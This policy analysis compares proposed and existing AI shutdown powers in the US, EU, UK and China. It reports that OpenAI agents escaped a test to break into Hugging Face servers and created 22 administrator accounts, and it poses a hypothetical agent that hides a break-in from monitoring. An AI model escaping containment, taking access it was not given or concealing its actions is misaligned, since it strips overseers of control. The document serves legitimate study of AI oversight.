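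The Hugging Face incident is a closer case. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two obstacles: the agents were taking part in a test, and OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. The second obstacle may be smaller than it looks, because the draft defines a covered system only by its development cost. OpenAI would qualify as a covered company through the models it already sells, and DHS could argue that the company also has duties for its unreleased models.

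The exclusion for testing is more difficult. OpenAI could point out that the break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation", as it said in a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. DHS could answer that the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's production servers were not part of one. But the draft never defines "other structured testing". DHS would have the better argument, because the exclusion makes much more sense as a way to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely than as an excuse for a test that escapes onto someone else's computers. One sentence about escapes would remove the doubt. Congress would have to write it, because the draft lets DHS revise the definitions of companies and systems but not of incidents. Roll Call reports that DHS's cybersecurity agency would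 also set the rules on incidents, so the introduced version may differ from the draft on this point.

Even if the bill had applied, a shutdown order would have added little, because OpenAI began containing its agents the day it linked them to the break-in. The bill would have given it 15 days to report. DHS's power to verify a shutdown through audits and inspections might have been more useful, since OpenAI at first missed a version of the model that was still running.

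### How would an order and an appeal work?

The secretary of homeland security would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that protects computer networks and critical infrastructure. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement. The company would have to carry out the measures in the order, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would verify compliance and send Congress a report on the incident and its decision.

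A company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If DHS issued an order at noon on a Monday and the company petitioned at noon on Wednesday, DHS would have until the following Monday to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The officials who had issued the order would also decide the petition, so the first independent review would come from the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. The company would have 60 days to file there, and the draft sets no deadline for the court's decision.

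This procedure is still a clear improvement on the June letter, which came without a published finding or any obvious route to a court. But only the company under the order could use it, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech would have no right to petition under the bill. The draft also sets no expiry date for orders and no test for when DHS must lift one, so a company might fix the problem and still have to persuade the department to let it resume.

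### Could a company afford to disobey?

After giving a company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, DHS could fine it up to $2 million a day for breaking its ordinary duties and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher maximum, 25 days of fines would equal a full year of qualifying revenue for a company that only just meets the $500 million threshold.

The largest companies could afford the maximum fine. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day, so the fine would be roughly 16% of a day's revenue. Any model that earns more than $7.3 billion a year brings in over $20 million a day, so on revenue alone, its owner would lose less by paying the fine than by switching the model off. A fine set as a share of revenue would avoid this problem.

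A court order is the more serious threat to a large company. DHS could refer a violation to the attorney general, who could sue in federal court. A company that disobeyed an injunction would risk being held in contempt.

The draft also does not count a failure caused by a technical defect as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This exception is reasonable for a late report caused by a software fault. Read literally, though, it would also excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency, as long as the company repaired the mechanism within a month.

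### Which bills would leave the switch with companies?

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sponsors the AI Emergency Button Act, and Representative Tom Kean has a House version. Kennedy's bill would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but would let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul feared that a broad mandate would cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyse prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy refused because he thought another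 study would cause delay.

California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. That meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, but only those under the developer's control, so the clause did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would have held the switch, and the state attorney general would have had to go to court, although TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes the bill as an attempt to create a government-accessible kill switch.

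Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. The objection also applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which has the same $100 million figure, although DHS could change that figure by rule. California's later safety law, SB 53, left out the shutdown clause.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, mainly concerns organisations that run AI agents. It would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish guidance on finding and controlling these agents. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the guidance would cover how to track agents, verify who built them, monitor their actions and decide whether each use is acceptable. IANS's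 *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that the standards would also cover shutting agents down.

This kind of guidance does not give anyone the power to shut down an agent, and NIST does not enforce its standards, but it may help in more cases than the AI Kill Switch Act would. The mail-order firm can already shut down its harness, but it has trouble noticing that the agent is billing the wrong people and knowing who should stop it. In the Hugging Face incident, too, nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents they were.

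The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would instead give a shutdown power to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. Because this standard covers harm that hasn't happened yet, the power could apply to the pathogen example and could stop work on a model before release. But officials would have to predict a catastrophe, and that judgement is harder to make and to review than whether a listed event has happened.

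### Who should hold the switch?

The best argument for letting the government order a shutdown is that a company bears the full cost of stopping its own product but only part of the harm if it carries on. The Hugging Face incident shows that a company can make the wrong decision even without bad faith. OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue. Under Kennedy's bill, OpenAI would have had a shutdown switch but would still have let the run continue.

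Some of the supporters' other arguments justify requiring a shutdown switch, but not letting officials use it. In the press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to brakes, which allow cars to go fast, and predicts that developers with good controls will win customers in high-stakes markets. That may well be true, but it would be equally true if only the developers could use the controls. The release also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. It is unclear from the result, as described there, whether those voters wanted officials or companies to use it.

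Opponents of giving the government power to shut down AI systems can point to its conduct in 2026. The Commerce Department took two models offline without publishing its evidence, and a court struck down the government's supply-chain designation of Anthropic. An official who wanted to punish a company could use the AI Kill Switch Act as a pretext, because its definition of loss of control covers many minor events.

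Even without the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would still have the power to shut down AI models. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Rozenshtein's article on the June order, which concludes that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for using it. A law with a defined trigger, a report to Congress and judicial review would restrain officials better than a letter about exports, but only if they had to use it, and the draft makes it optional. Congress could fix that by making the new procedure the only way to shut down a model for safety reasons and keeping export law for actual exports.

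At Anthropic's May revenue rate, a mistaken one-day shutdown of all its products would cost the company more than $100 million, the amount of damage that qualifies as a covered incident. An 18-day shutdown, the length of the June order, would cost about $2.3 billion, not counting customers' losses. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the problem of how companies that depend on these models would keep operating. The draft offers no compensation to them or to the developer, whereas section 706 of the Communications Act requires the government to pay the owners of facilities it closes.

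Paul's worry about medical software is relevant here, though he raised it against a different bill. A small company that makes a prescription checker would be far below the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold and would not have to build anything. But if the checker ran on a covered model, an order to the model's provider could switch it off in every surgery that used it.

Supporters can point to some safeguards against wrongful shutdowns. Orders must be proportionate, and DHS could tell a company to suspend some accounts instead of the whole model. When DHS writes its rules, it must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and it may require companies to have backup systems ready. A company under an order must keep the model's weights so it can restore the model after a mistake. Nobody can reverse ten deaths, so I would accept some wrongful shutdowns if they were short, but the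 draft does not limit how long an order can last.

Another worry is that attackers might seize the shutdown mechanism and turn off a service that hospitals or banks need. This danger already exists for hosted models. Anthropic obeyed the June order with controls that no law had required it to build. A shutdown mechanism also has to work even when an agent has gained some control of the system. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its human controllers. The article treats this as science fiction, but OpenAI's agents did create 22 administrator accounts in July.

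In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) criticize lawmakers for leaving unclear who could order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act clearly states who could order one. The weakest part of the bill is its test for when an order is justified, because it permits orders over trivial events and forbids them in some cases of grave danger.

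### Where do the bills stand?

| Measure | Who would decide on a shutdown | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | DHS | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Paul blocked the Senate shortcut on 16 September 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation running the agent, with guidance from NIST | Sponsors announced it in September 2026; no reported vote |
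| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The commerce secretary | Trahan was rewriting it in November 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | The developer | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |

Reports disagree about when the Stop Rogue AI Act was introduced in Congress. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) said its sponsors were introducing it on 3 September, but WLRN still listed it as awaiting formal introduction on 16 September. By 21 September, IANS described it as introduced.

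Any federal bill still pending will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu said in November that Congress could pass his AI Kill Switch Act before then, and PRIA lists 12 cosponsors, including two Republicans. The obvious way to pass it would be to attach it to the annual defence bill. However, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) names four bills whose provisions lawmakers were circulating for inclusion, and the AI Kill Switch Act is not among them. The FRONTIER Act's chances have also become less certain. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By the end of November, Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

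The sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in January, but the AI Kill Switch Act may then have better prospects. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, and their party will control both chambers. Moran, his Republican partner, co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety. The bill would still need Republican votes. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. That is fewer than the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. WLRN reported that President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

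## What can authorities in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China order?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to tell developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and to fine developers that refuse. The US Congress is still debating a similar power. Britain has no shutdown power written for AI, and a backbench attempt to create one in June 2026 lacked government support. Chinese regulators have been able to suspend AI services under AI-specific rules since 2023.

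### From an alert to a fine in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the Commission, acting through its AI Office, in charge of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated copy of the law, confirms that the Act applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest rules are for models with systemic risk, the most capable class. The Act presumes a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Publishing such a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer.

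A case can start with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. An alert does not restrict the model, and the Commission does not have to act on it. The Commission can also act without an alert, for example after a complaint from a company that has built a product on the model.

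The AI Office can ask the developer for documents under Article 91. If the documents are not enough, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model, including access that the developer's own staff do not have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the testers are doing.

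The shutdown power is in Article 93. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The article does not set that condition for a withdrawal or recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect similar evidence, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

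If a hosted model gave customers instructions for making a pathogen, the Commission could have it restricted before anyone was hurt, which the AI Kill Switch Act would probably not allow.

The Act calls these measures requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to carry one out. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue. A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose that much in about 55 days if it withdrew from the EU. A developer that considered only revenue might therefore prefer to pay the fine rather than withdraw a model permanently, unless it expected further fines.

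Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. The developer can ask to see the Commission's file. If the Commission imposes a fine, the developer can challenge the decision in the EU courts, although a lawsuit does not automatically suspend it.

Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and in particular can stop a developer from making a model available. It needs an urgent reason, such as a threat of serious harm to health, and evidence that on its face shows a breach of the AI Act. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* highlighted this power when the regulation was still a draft.

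The need for an apparent breach limits this power, because a developer might follow every rule and still have a dangerous model. In practice, the danger would often suggest that the developer had neglected its duty to reduce systemic risks. A developer could also argue that the Commission has no power to order interim measures. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention them, and the implementing regulation is supposed to settle only how the Commission conducts evaluations and proceedings. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only sets out when it may do so early. I think the reply is reasonable, but a developer facing a sudden ban would challenge it in court.

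### Is an agent a model or a system?

The AI Act treats a model as one component of an AI system, which it defines as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Adding a harness and tools to a model produces an agent, which is an AI system. An agent can therefore fall under both the rules for models and the rules for AI systems, and different authorities may enforce them.

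National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that takes unsafe toys off the shelves, supervise most AI systems. Under Article 79, an authority that has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether it complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it, with a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. The authority can direct these orders at whoever runs an agent as well as whoever built it.

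At present, however, few of the Act's rules apply to most agents. Its main requirements for AI systems cover high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. One of these requirements, in Article 14, is that a person be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, the first package of amendments to the Act, entered into force, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

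Article 14 requires a shutdown capability, and the people who oversee the system decide when to use it. If a mail-order firm's agent billed people who owe nothing, the firm would probably not have to provide this capability even in 2028, because debt collection is not on the list of high-risk uses. Consumer law would give an authority a better way to stop the false bills.

Under the new Article 75 in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission's AI Office is also the sole supervisor of an AI system if the same company or group of companies developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and systems that police forces and banks provide. The office is also in charge of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to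 Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

For example, if OpenAI sells an agent that runs on an OpenAI model, the AI Office supervises both. If another company builds its own agent on the same model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. A national authority also supervises a customer who runs OpenAI's agent, because the AI Office has sole authority over operators only if they belong to the same corporate group as the developer.

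The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over the agents in its charge. It can enter and seal business premises in the EU, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. Under the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety checks, it can also require a company to withdraw a product, recall it or make it inoperable, which is the closest EU law comes to a power to shut an agent down. Before ordering a withdrawal, recall or shutdown, the office must find a breach, send its preliminary findings to the company and warn the national authorities concerned, and then give the company a reasonable period to comply. The company may instead offer commitments, which the office can make binding. The office can impose periodic penalty payments on a company that refuses an inspection or withholds formally demanded information.

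### What does the exclusion for testing leave out?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, so the Commission cannot order the withdrawal of a dangerous model that a developer is only testing in its own laboratory. The Act's preamble also exempts some models that a company uses purely internally, but not models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to their obligations. A developer that used such a model internally for more than testing could therefore still have duties under the Act.

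The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. That definition fits a company that tries out a recruitment system on real applicants, but it fits the Hugging Face incident poorly because nobody intended OpenAI's agents to leave their test environment.

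The exclusion would not protect OpenAI over the models it had already released, because it covers only what happens before release. For the unreleased model, OpenAI could argue that everything took place during a test. The Commission's best answer would be that a break-in at another company is no longer testing, much as the Department of Homeland Security could argue under the American bill. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the law's rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The preamble's statement on models with systemic risk supports her view, but a model that a developer only tests and never releases still seems to fall under the exclusion.

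### What has the Commission done so far?

The Commission first used its investigatory powers under the AI Act in late August 2026, when its AI Office sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, which is more likely to be right because his firm represents such developers before the EU authorities.

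Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first concerned security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. Arab 48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab 48 may have merged the two sets, so it is uncertain how many developers had to answer questions about dangerous models.

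The letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company may leave a simple request about an AI system unanswered, although it risks a fine if it gives a false answer. For models, however, ignoring a request can lead to a fine of up to 3% of turnover, according to Mondaq.

On 11 September, a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), quoting the news agency AFP in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall over particular incidents. Regnier also said that the AI Act was "fully enforced", which was an exaggeration because the EU had postponed the high-risk rules six weeks earlier.

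According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments to examine the most advanced models because it does not want to depend on what developers tell it. It is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI but would not say which of their models are available in the EU. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has set up complaint and whistleblower channels and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

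It is hard to tell whether the office has enough people. The Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but that figure included staff working on innovation, research and international policy. The Omnibus entitles the office to "adequate resources" without giving a number. The office can bring in outside experts to test models, and it will probably have to. Investigating a single advanced model could occupy a specialist team for months, while the office also reads replies to its requests and supervises a growing number of agents.

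As of early December 2026, the Commission's publicly reported actions against model developers were requests, discussions and warnings. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply with their duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

### Could a British minister shut down a data centre?

In 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the closest British equivalent to the AI Kill Switch Act, an amendment (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates the rules for protecting the computer networks behind essential services. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, eleven MPs and Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, supported the amendment, but the government did not endorse it.

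Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) gives the text. Ministers could have made regulations allowing the Secretary of State to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system in it. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that three things were true:

- something had compromised the security or operation of a relevant network;
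- an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused or contributed to this;
- the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed to obey, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to do so would have been a criminal offence. The exercises are the most practical part of the proposal, because OpenAI might have learned from a drill that it would have trouble shutting down its agents, as it did in July. After a shutdown, a data centre would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before it reopened.

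The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. The proposal also allowed a challenge in the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements and order compensation. But this right was narrower than the press coverage suggested, applying only when officials closed premises or turned off systems because they suspected that a data centre had broken its duties. A company that had only received a shutdown direction would have had to rely on judicial review, the ordinary way of challenging a minister's decision.

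The amendment's text does not really support Andrea Miotti, Control AI's chief executive, who said that it would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. An emergency has to involve an AI system that is "used or deployed", which the amendment defines as available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, so a model still in training does not qualify. The amendment would have required drills at data centres that train such models, but it would not have let the minister shut down a data centre until a system was in use and a network was compromised.

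The power would also have been limited by geography, because a British minister cannot close a building in Virginia, where an American company may be running the model that British customers use. In the Commons debate on 16 June, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, raised the opposite problem, British dependence on American suppliers. She cited the US government's withdrawal of Fable 5 from foreigners four days earlier as a warning, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

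MPs debated NC12 that day along with many other amendments. NC12 very probably went no further, because it lacked government support and a government with a large majority rarely loses such a vote. The bill moved on to the House of Lords, where peers were still tabling amendments in late August, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

The bill contains a more general power that might partly serve the same purpose. According to a UK Parliament memorandum, the Secretary of State could direct regulated organisations to take proportionate action against threats to national security. It is less clear whether the Secretary of State could order them to switch something off. In February, the Liberal Democrat David Chadwick proposed an explicit power to make them "remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities", according to TheyWorkForYou's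 *Clause 43* (2026).

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the UK law in force that comes closest to a shutdown power. It lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations could forbid an activity or take control of property, so ministers could order a data centre to close. They must first conclude that existing law is too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although the government can make new ones. The government did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, which suggests that a minister would hesitate to use them against an AI agent.

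Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 is narrower. It lets the Secretary of State direct the regulator Ofcom to suspend or restrict a communications network or service to protect the public or national security. As with section 706 of the American Communications Act, it is doubtful whether a company that runs an AI model provides a communications service. Ofcom could more easily cut the model's connection, but this would also disrupt service for everyone else who uses the same network.

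### How do Chinese regulators suspend a service?

China regulates AI mainly through the services that companies offer to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for people in mainland China. Most agents sold to consumers fit that description. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they would not cover a Chinese laboratory's internal tests or an agent that a firm uses only in its own office.

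Under Article 21, regulators use existing laws if those already set a penalty for the violation. Otherwise they can warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. A breach of the rules on content or training data is enough for regulators to act, without an accident, a certain number of deaths or a finding that an AI system has escaped control.

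Article 14 also requires providers that find illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a customer uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must warn them, limit the service's functions or cut them off. A Chinese provider that discovered a customer's agent breaking into computers would therefore have a legal duty to act without waiting for an order.

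A Chinese regulator has little hold over a foreign company with no staff or assets in the country. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, ask other agencies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. Blocking protects users in China from a hosted model but does not affect the agent itself.

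The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, reinforces these powers, mainly through its penalties. For serious violations, such as failing to stop the spread of illegal information, regulators can suspend a business, close its website or app, or revoke its licence. The amendments also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, but losing a licence would matter far more to a large developer. A new article commits the state to monitoring AI risks and strengthening AI safety supervision, but it does not create a shutdown procedure. In a major public-security emergency, the authorities can restrict network communications in a particular area with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet.

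Chinese regulators often use their powers over AI services. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration said the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including apps and agents. The campaign targeted problems such as fake images, unregistered services and tools for impersonating people, so it is weak evidence of how the authorities would handle an agent that resisted its operator. But it shows that they can act against many small providers at once, which neither the Commission nor the American government has tried.

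A provider can ask for an administrative review of a penalty or sue the agency that imposed it, but neither step normally suspends the penalty. Chinese courts are under the leadership of the Communist Party, so a company has less reason to expect a judge to overrule the internet regulator on national security.

### How do the powers compare?

| Power | Trigger | Addressee | Speed | Appeal | Penalty |
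|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93: general-purpose models | A measure is "necessary and appropriate"; interim measures need urgency and an apparent breach | The model's developer | No fixed deadline; interim measures can come before formal proceedings | EU courts | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, Articles 75 to 75c: agents built on the same company's model | A breach of the AI Act | The company that developed both | A reasonable period after preliminary findings | EU courts | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches, plus periodic payments for obstruction |
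| EU, Article 79: other AI systems | A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a breach | The system's developer, sellers or operator | At most 15 working days to comply | National courts | Up to €15 million or 3% for most breaches; up to €35 million or 7% for banned practices |
| UK, NC12 (proposed) | A compromised network and a catastrophic risk | Data centres | On the minister's direction | Judicial review; High Court relief against enforcement action | A criminal offence for breaking the duties to prepare |
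| UK, Civil Contingencies Act | An emergency that threatens serious damage | Anyone whom the regulations name | As soon as ministers make regulations | Judicial review | Up to three months in prison, or a fine |
| China, generative AI measures and Cybersecurity Law | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | The company that offers the service | No fixed waiting period | Administrative review or a lawsuit | Suspension, closure or loss of licence; fines of up to 10 million yuan |

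## Which laws oblige developers to prevent the release of a dangerous agent?

No US statute written for AI forbids developers from releasing a model that has failed their own safety tests. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in stages from January 2027. EU law requires developers to reduce serious risks, and those that have signed an official code of practice have promised to release a model only if they find its risks acceptable. China goes furthest by requiring many AI services to register with the authorities before they open to the public.

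The American laws and the EU's rules for models apply to the developer of the model inside an agent, not to a company that only writes a harness. To compare them, suppose a developer tests a new model as an agent before release. In one of 50 runs, the agent breaks into a computer outside the test and hides this from the developer's monitoring.

### What happens in California after a bad test?

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the law, the count includes any later retraining by the developer. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. All of a company's revenue counts, so a new model from an established developer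 is covered from its first day. It is uncertain whether the same is true under the AI Kill Switch Act. A start-up's first model would escape most of SB 53's duties.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must describe how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it adds, and how it reviews both before a release. It must also cover models that get round the developer's oversight while the company uses them internally.

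A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
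- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 does not specify which test result is bad enough to stop a release, so the developer in the example has to consult its own plan. If the plan rules out releasing a model that hides break-ins, going ahead would be a violation. If the plan requires only that senior managers review the result, they can do so and release the model anyway.

The developer could also change the plan. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. Read literally, the law would let a company drop a limit that blocked a model's release, release the model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

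The company would find it harder to keep the test result secret, because by the day of release it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and the results. It may black out details to protect trade secrets or public safety. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but has no power to delay the release.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic takes in that much in about 11 minutes, at the revenue it reported in May 2026. A large developer would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

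The legislature reasoned that the major developers already published such plans voluntarily, but not consistently enough to protect the public. SB 53 turns their promises into legal duties. This is an improvement, but it also gives developers a reason to keep their plans vague, because a stricter plan creates far more ways to break the law.

### Did New York keep its ban on risky releases?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally went further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it. The version she signed prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a similar ban. The developer in the example would have had to argue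 that a one-in-50 chance of a hidden break-in was reasonable, and a judge could have disagreed.

The amended law that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed the restriction on deployment, a yearly independent audit and special protection for whistleblowers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the entire original article and replaces it with one that largely copies California's.

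The only remaining prohibition is a filing requirement. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names its owners, offices and contacts, and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The prohibition applies even to harmless models, but it would not stop a developer with a current statement from releasing the agent that hides its break-ins.

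New York improved on California in one respect, by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that will enforce the filing rules and can require additional reports. The department has experience with banks' cybersecurity incidents, so it may ask better questions than an emergency agency would.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |
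| If the developer's tests go badly | It must follow its own plan | It must follow its own plan | It must follow its own plan, and an auditor checks |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
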